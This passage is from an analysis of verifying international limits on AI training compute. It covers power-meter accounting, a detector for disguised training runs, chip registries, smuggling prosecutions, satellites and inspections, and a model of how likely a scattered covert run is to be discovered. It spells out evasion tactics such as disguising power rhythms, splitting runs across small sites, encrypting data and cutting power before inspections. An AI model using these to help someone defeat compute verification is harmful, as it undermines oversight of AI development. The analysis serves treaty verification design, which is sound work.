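Watching for longer does not solve the problem. Random noise in the meter averages out, but the operator controls how much energy each operation uses and can keep it low every month, so it acts like a systematic error that the violator has chosen. The plutonium calculations treat measurement errors as the result of chance, which lets an inspector calculate a detection probability, but a limit on what the operator can hide is not enough to calculate one.

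Similar ambiguities can add up across machines. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server's readings fit either 100 units of work type A or 200 of type B, and a second server's readings fit either 200 units of type A or 100 of type B. An operator could declare 100 units on each server while doing 200 on each. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring that declared work be arranged almost as efficiently as possible, which here would mean 200 units per server.

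A power meter can also help inspectors tell what kind of work the chips are doing. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which gives their power use a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, it recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% chance of a false alarm.

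The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows. The team then added a sequential test that accumulates evidence from one window to the next. It caught 44% of these disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day, with a false alarm probability of about 0.1% per run. The disguise also nearly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model.

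An inspector can continue this test indefinitely, as with the power-one tests used for plutonium. But in 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would not have caught them however long it continued.

The simulation also concerned a training run that dominated the data centre. Its honest data centre already included four small training runs, each using 1.25% of the peak power for AI work. The year-long run in the example would use about 0.8% of the chips' computing, so it would look like another of these small runs. If the violator instead used all the chips for about six hours each month, the monthly total would be the same, but the bursts would be much easier to detect. To pass both kinds of test, a violator would have to keep the run small at every moment as well as in every monthly account.

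### Records instead of stocks

Inspectors can uncover an old plutonium theft by measuring a plant's stock again more accurately, because the stolen plutonium is still missing a year later. Past computing leaves no stock to measure. If nobody recorded the power use or kept the intermediate results, inspectors can't recover them. The trained model remains, but it is a file that is easy to copy and hide.

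Errors in measuring a plutonium plant's stock mostly cancel in the running total. A computing balance has no stock, only flows, so none of its systematic error cancels this way.

Scher and Thiergart propose that operators keep everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at different stages. Inspectors could then check parts of an old declaration by running them again, which they cannot do with plutonium. Baker and colleagues add that saving programs for later analysis might deter long violations, because inspectors may have better methods by the time the run ends.

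Keeping such records conflicts with secrecy, because training data and users' requests can contain medical or classified information. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might store the records for only a few days, especially if inspectors find no discrepancy. That may be long enough to investigate a suspicious day, but a slow run may become visible only in the yearly total, when the detailed records from its first months would be gone. Inspectors could keep the monthly totals and still run a cumulative test, but they would have much less evidence for investigating an alarm.

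Legitimate computing also varies more than the work of a steadily operating reprocessing plant. Data centres switch between training, answering users' requests and work unrelated to AI, and each uses the chips differently. Meta saw the speed of even a single training run vary by 1–2% with the time of day. An inspector who estimated the normal error from last year's work may therefore have the wrong figure for this year.

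### How much computing must inspectors account for?

The proposals do not give a required percentage. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors should classify a "significant portion" of chip time as permitted, while Baker and colleagues ask for a high fraction, ideally 100%. Baker and colleagues focus on violations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they think outside sensors would suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small undeclared share.

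If a hidden run needs V units of computing in total and the data centre can do C units in the period, inspectors must account for a share greater than 1 − V/C of the computing to rule the run out. The table gives this minimum share for the example data centre with 100,000 chips, assuming perfect measurements.

| Size of the hidden run | Completed within a month | Completed within a year | Completed within two years |
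|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 90.5% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 99.0% | 99.92% | 99.96% |

A violator who trains more slowly needs a smaller share of the chips, so the inspector has to account for a larger share of the total. The required share also rises when an agreement covers more sites. For all twelve data centres together, it is 99.2% for a 10²⁵ FLOP run after only one month.

The treaty draft's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which the example data centre can do in about seven hours. By the rule of thumb from nuclear accounting, detecting that amount in the yearly total with 95% probability requires a standard deviation of at most 0.024% of the year's computing. Judging by the power measurements, accounting could not come close to that precision. At such a large data centre, accounting by power use could help enforce a much higher threshold, but enforcing the draft's limit would require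 other kinds of verification.

Limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would not require an exact total of the computing done. Answering users' requests needs little communication between groups, while conventional training needs a great deal. If the limits work, inspectors can count those chips as unavailable for a large run without knowing exactly what they did, and repeated calculations no longer matter. However, training methods that need little communication could defeat the limits.

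Baker and colleagues expect security features built into the chips to leave smaller margins of error than outside sensors, but these features have unsolved security problems and might require replacing existing chips. They think outside sensors are more likely to suit the early years of an agreement, since a given level of capability will require less computing over time. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

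Even perfect accounts of computing power would cover only registered chips. They would omit an unregistered data centre, just as plutonium accounts omit an undeclared nuclear plant. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check a known cluster for undeclared work, but treats undeclared chips as a separate problem. Inspectors would have to find those chips by other means.

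A violator can also combine the two. Suppose half of the 10²⁵ FLOP run takes place on unregistered chips and the other half is spread over a year in the registered data centre. With independent monthly errors of 1%, the cumulative test has a 0.39 probability of detecting the registered half, compared with 0.86 for the whole run. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by halving the threshold for each check. Inspectors would then need to be able to detect 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the registered data centre and the same amount outside it.

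## Does a longer or more scattered operation run a greater risk of discovery?

A covert operation is more likely to be discovered if it lasts longer or uses more sites, but a training run of fixed size takes longer with fewer sites, so every pattern carries some minimum risk. The size of that risk depends on how often informants talk and how well inspectors can trace chips, and nobody has measured either for AI.

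The table lists ways to find the chips that compute accounting misses, and shows how the violator's choices affect each method's chance of success.

| Method | More sites | More months | Larger sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Chip registry | Higher, because the run needs more chips at once | Little effect | Higher |
| Financial intelligence | Higher | Somewhat higher | Higher |
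| Satellites and electricity records | Little effect if every site is small | Little effect | Much higher |
| Challenge inspections | Higher | Higher | Somewhat higher |

### People who might talk

Every site needs people to install the chips and keep them running, and any of these people could report the operation. Scher and colleagues list AI researchers, data-centre operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors among those involved. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes people as the leakiest part of any secure project and says the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak.

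A small team can run one secure building, but a scattered network needs technicians at every site. Rahman therefore expects the risk that someone will report the operation to grow in proportion to the number of sites. The risk also grows with time, because the same people have another chance each month to change their minds.

How much scattering a run raises the risk of discovery depends on the run's size. MIRI argues that a scattered run would need tens of thousands of sites, and that no violator could be sure every technician would keep quiet. Rahman's simulations give much lower numbers. With sites at the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and about two years to train, a violator would need about 4,700 sites for 10²⁶ FLOP, 34 for 10²⁵ and two for 10²⁴, which a handful of trusted people could look after.

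Rewards could encourage insiders to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, and the US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman considers such programmes highly effective against private groups but weak against states, because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders in another. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect states to sign a strict agreement only when concern about AI is widespread, and some insiders would then probably share that concern.

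Intelligence agencies could also look for people likely to do forbidden research. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that AI projects seem harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. Chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips.

### Can a registry account for every chip?

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. The violator needs the chips before training starts, so the risk of exposure depends mainly on how many are missing from the registry. Doubling the length of a run halves the number of chips it needs, so a violator who trains more slowly is harder to catch through the registry.

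*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips as more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies could follow new chips from the factory to a monitored building.

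Chips that are already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further work will trace many of the others but leave about a million unaccounted for. If each were equal to one H100, they would fill 62,500 sites at the treaty draft's limit.

A state could also hide chips before an agreement begins. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate, quoted in a comment on *additional research for plan a*, assumes competent American enforcement. Of today's 20.2 million chips, 0.1% would be about 20,000.

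Criminal cases from 2026 suggest that large numbers of chips can get past existing controls. Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At the prices Rahman uses, $2.5 billion would buy about 61,000 H100s with their servers. The group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector, so an inspector who only counts machines may record chips as present after they have been smuggled out.

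In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the illegal sale of AI servers to Chinese customers. They described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure in a scheme involving 130 B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the total would have been about 1,040 chips, enough for 65 sites of 16 even if each chip were no faster than an H100. Illegal exports apparently continued even though the United States had relaxed its restrictions (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). In October, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company whom they accuse of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers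 To China*.

These are accusations, and they concern export controls, which don't require a record of every chip in the world. Fewer chips might go missing under a registry that both governments enforced. But the cases include only smuggling that somebody noticed, and a government that wanted to cheat could help the smugglers.

Future chips could report their location by answering signals from servers at known places, since the delay in a chip's reply limits how far it can be from the server. Rahman notes that a large group of chips going silent would alert the authorities. Most existing chips lack this feature, and an operator who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

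### Following the money

Financial investigators look for unexplained purchases, chip rentals and hiring. Most of the cost of a covert run is equipment bought at the start, so a short run on many sites leaves a larger financial trail than a long run on a few. At Rahman's prices, equipping 1,200 sites with 16 H100s each would cost nearly $1 billion. Equipping 49 such sites, which could do the same computing in about two years, would cost about $40 million. Wages, rent and electricity add to the trail every month.

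Rahman thinks investigators could easily detect private purchases in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Splitting them into smaller purchases may not help, because banks already look for customers who split payments to stay below a reporting limit. But the smuggling cases show that very large orders can pass through intermediaries, at least for a while. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds gaps in enforcement even though US rules require exporters to trace a chip's final user. And Rahman's cheapest run above 10²⁴ FLOP needs only $1.6 million of equipment, which would hardly stand out.

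Purchase records can reveal a buyer whom sellers failed to report, though a secret project would presumably not publish its orders. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* uses thousands of documents that the Chinese military published about its AI purchases to conclude that the military is acquiring advanced American chips.

### What satellites and electricity records can reveal

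Satellites need no cooperation from the inspected state, but they detect large buildings, so they can miss a large operation split among small ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, but smaller data centres are clearly harder to tell apart from ordinary structures. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

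Electricity records have the same weakness. A site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. A site with 16 uses much less. A violator can therefore divide a visible facility into many small ones that neither method is likely to find. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if the violator also conceals the facilities, inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

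More months of satellite images do little to help inspectors distinguish a small data centre from an ordinary building. Longer observation helps more once inspectors have found a site and can meter its power, as simulations by Kimpson and colleagues showed. Their detector needs only two readings a second from a meter that inspectors could attach to an existing power cable.

### Inspections at short notice

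In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Rahman cites a precedent in which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

If inspectors chose buildings at random, their chance of finding part of the network would grow with the number of hidden sites and the number of months they operated. At 18 visits a year among 3,000 candidate buildings, each hidden site would have a 0.05% chance of a visit each month. With 100 hidden sites, the inspectors could expect to find 0.6 of them in a year. Among a million candidate buildings, they could expect to find only 0.0018. Inspectors therefore need evidence such as a tip, a missing chip or a suspicious payment to narrow down the candidates.

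### A model of the trade-off

Rahman concluded that enforcement pushes violators towards short runs, while the visibility of large operations pushes them towards long ones. A simple model with assumed rates illustrates how the two effects combine.

Suppose a run uses s identical sites for T months. The expected number of discoveries is

a × s + b × T + h × s × T

Here a is the risk of being discovered while setting up one site, for example when the violator buys and installs the chips. The monthly risk b comes from people at the centre who know the whole plan, and it does not depend on the number of sites. The risk h applies to each site in each month and includes the risk from technicians' visits and random inspections.

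The size of the run determines the number of site-months, N = s × T. A run of 1,200 site-months can use 100 sites for a year or 1,200 sites for a month. The last term is h × N in both cases, so the violator cannot reduce it by changing the pattern.

The other two terms pull in opposite directions. Replacing T with N/s gives

a × s + b × N/s + h × N

More sites increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is smallest when its derivative with respect to s is zero:

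a − b × N/s² = 0, so s = √(b × N/a)

With this number of sites, the first two terms are both equal to √(a × b × N). The expected number of discoveries is therefore at least

2√(a × b × N) + h × N

whatever pattern the violator chooses.

Suppose a = 0.01, b = 0.02, h = 0.0005 and N = 1,200. This h is the 0.05% a month from the example with 3,000 buildings. If every site has 16 H100-equivalents, 1,200 site-months amount to about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The violator's best choice is √2,400, or about 49 sites, for 24.5 months. The expected number of discoveries is then

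2√0.24 + 0.6 = 0.98 + 0.60 = 1.58

If discoveries happen independently of one another, the chance of none is e^(−1.58) = 0.21, so the chance of at least one is 79%.

| Sites | Months | From the number of sites | From duration | From site-months | Expected discoveries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 12.00 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 12.62 | above 99.9% |
| 200 | 6 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 2.72 | 93% |
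| 100 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.84 | 84% |
| 49 | 24.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 79% |
| 20 | 60 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 86% |
| 10 | 120 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 3.10 | 95% |

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) also treats discoveries as independent random events. It estimates that covert nuclear programmes were discovered at a rate of 0.11 a year between 1991 and 2024, or about one every nine years. That figure cannot be used as a value for b, because it leaves out the programmes that nobody found. Independence is also doubtful, because a state that keeps one site secret through strict discipline probably keeps its other sites secret in the same way.

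The model leaves out the extra site-months needed when work is split among sites, and including them would increase the risk of discovery. If a single site would need 1,200 site-months and the total grows with the number of sites at the rate Epoch AI estimated, the best choice becomes about 53 sites for four years. The expected number of discoveries rises to 2.8 and the chance of at least one to 94%.

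A violator may also be unable to wait that long. If rapid technical progress makes runs longer than 8.6 months pointless, a run of 1,200 site-months needs at least 140 sites. The chance of discovery would then be 89%, even if splitting the work across sites adds no overhead.

### Where should inspectors put their effort?

Inspectors need some methods that become more effective as the number of sites grows and others that become more effective over time. If b were zero, a very patient violator could avoid most of the risk by using very few sites. If a were zero, a violator could do the same by using a great many sites very briefly. In both cases only the last term would remain, and the guaranteed chance of discovery would fall from 79% to 45%.

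Doubling a or b raises the minimum number of expected discoveries from 1.58 to only 1.99, because the violator can offset part of the increase by changing the number of sites. Doubling h raises it to 2.18, and the violator cannot avoid that increase by choosing another pattern. With these rates, inspectors would gain most from improving the checks that apply to every site every month, if improving them costs no more than improving the others.

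Rules that make scattered training less efficient also help, because they increase N. Rahman found that a violator could stay below the treaty draft's limit on processing speed by using older chips with a lot of memory, which can hold larger models. MIRI has since added a memory limit of 1,280 GB per cluster. According to Rahman, this would force a violator to use about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality. If the run then needed five times as many site-months, the minimum expected number of discoveries in the example would rise from 1.58 to 5.2.

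The guarantee is weak for a small run, however. A run at the treaty draft's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 24 site-months. At the same rates, the violator would use seven sites for three and a half months and face a 14% chance of discovery.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed rates. If all three were ten times lower, the guaranteed chance of finding the larger run would be 15% instead of 79%. The 49 sites would need 784 H100-equivalents in total, fewer than the number of chips in the alleged Taiwanese scheme, so a registry would have to be very complete to keep *a* high.

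### What does one discovered site prove?

Finding one site proves little, because the treaty draft allows unregistered clusters below its limit. Connecting clusters for a larger run would violate the treaty, but MIRI notes that the operator of a single site could deny having done so.

Inspectors would have to find the connection between the sites. Rahman estimates that each site needs to exchange less than 40 megabits per second, which is slower than an average American home internet connection. Encryption hides the content, and the operator can disguise the traffic by varying it and sending it through intermediate servers. A power meter may show a rhythm typical of training, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar cycle also triggers their detector. Even a correct alarm would show only that the site was training something, which could be a small, legal model.

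The site's memory could provide much better evidence, because it may hold a complete copy of the model. If the model's size and abilities implied about 10²⁵ FLOP of training, a site with 16 H100s would have needed 20 years to do that much computing, so most of the work must have happened elsewhere. The training software might also contain the addresses of other sites. But an operator who expects an inspection could encrypt the stored files and cut the power when inspectors arrive. In some forms of scattered training, each site also holds only part of the model.

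The number of discoveries in the model therefore overstates the number of proven violations. If only one discovery in four led to proof, the 79% chance of discovery would become a 33% chance of proof. How much a discovery reveals also depends on its source. A technician may know about one building, while a defector from the central team could reveal the whole network.

Timing also affects what inspectors can prevent. If all the set-up risk falls at the beginning, the chance of a discovery in the first half of the run is about 64% in the example with 49 sites. But closing the discovered site would remove only 1/49 of the computing power, and newer training methods allow a run to continue when sites drop out. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation, before the violator can move the chips or erase the evidence.
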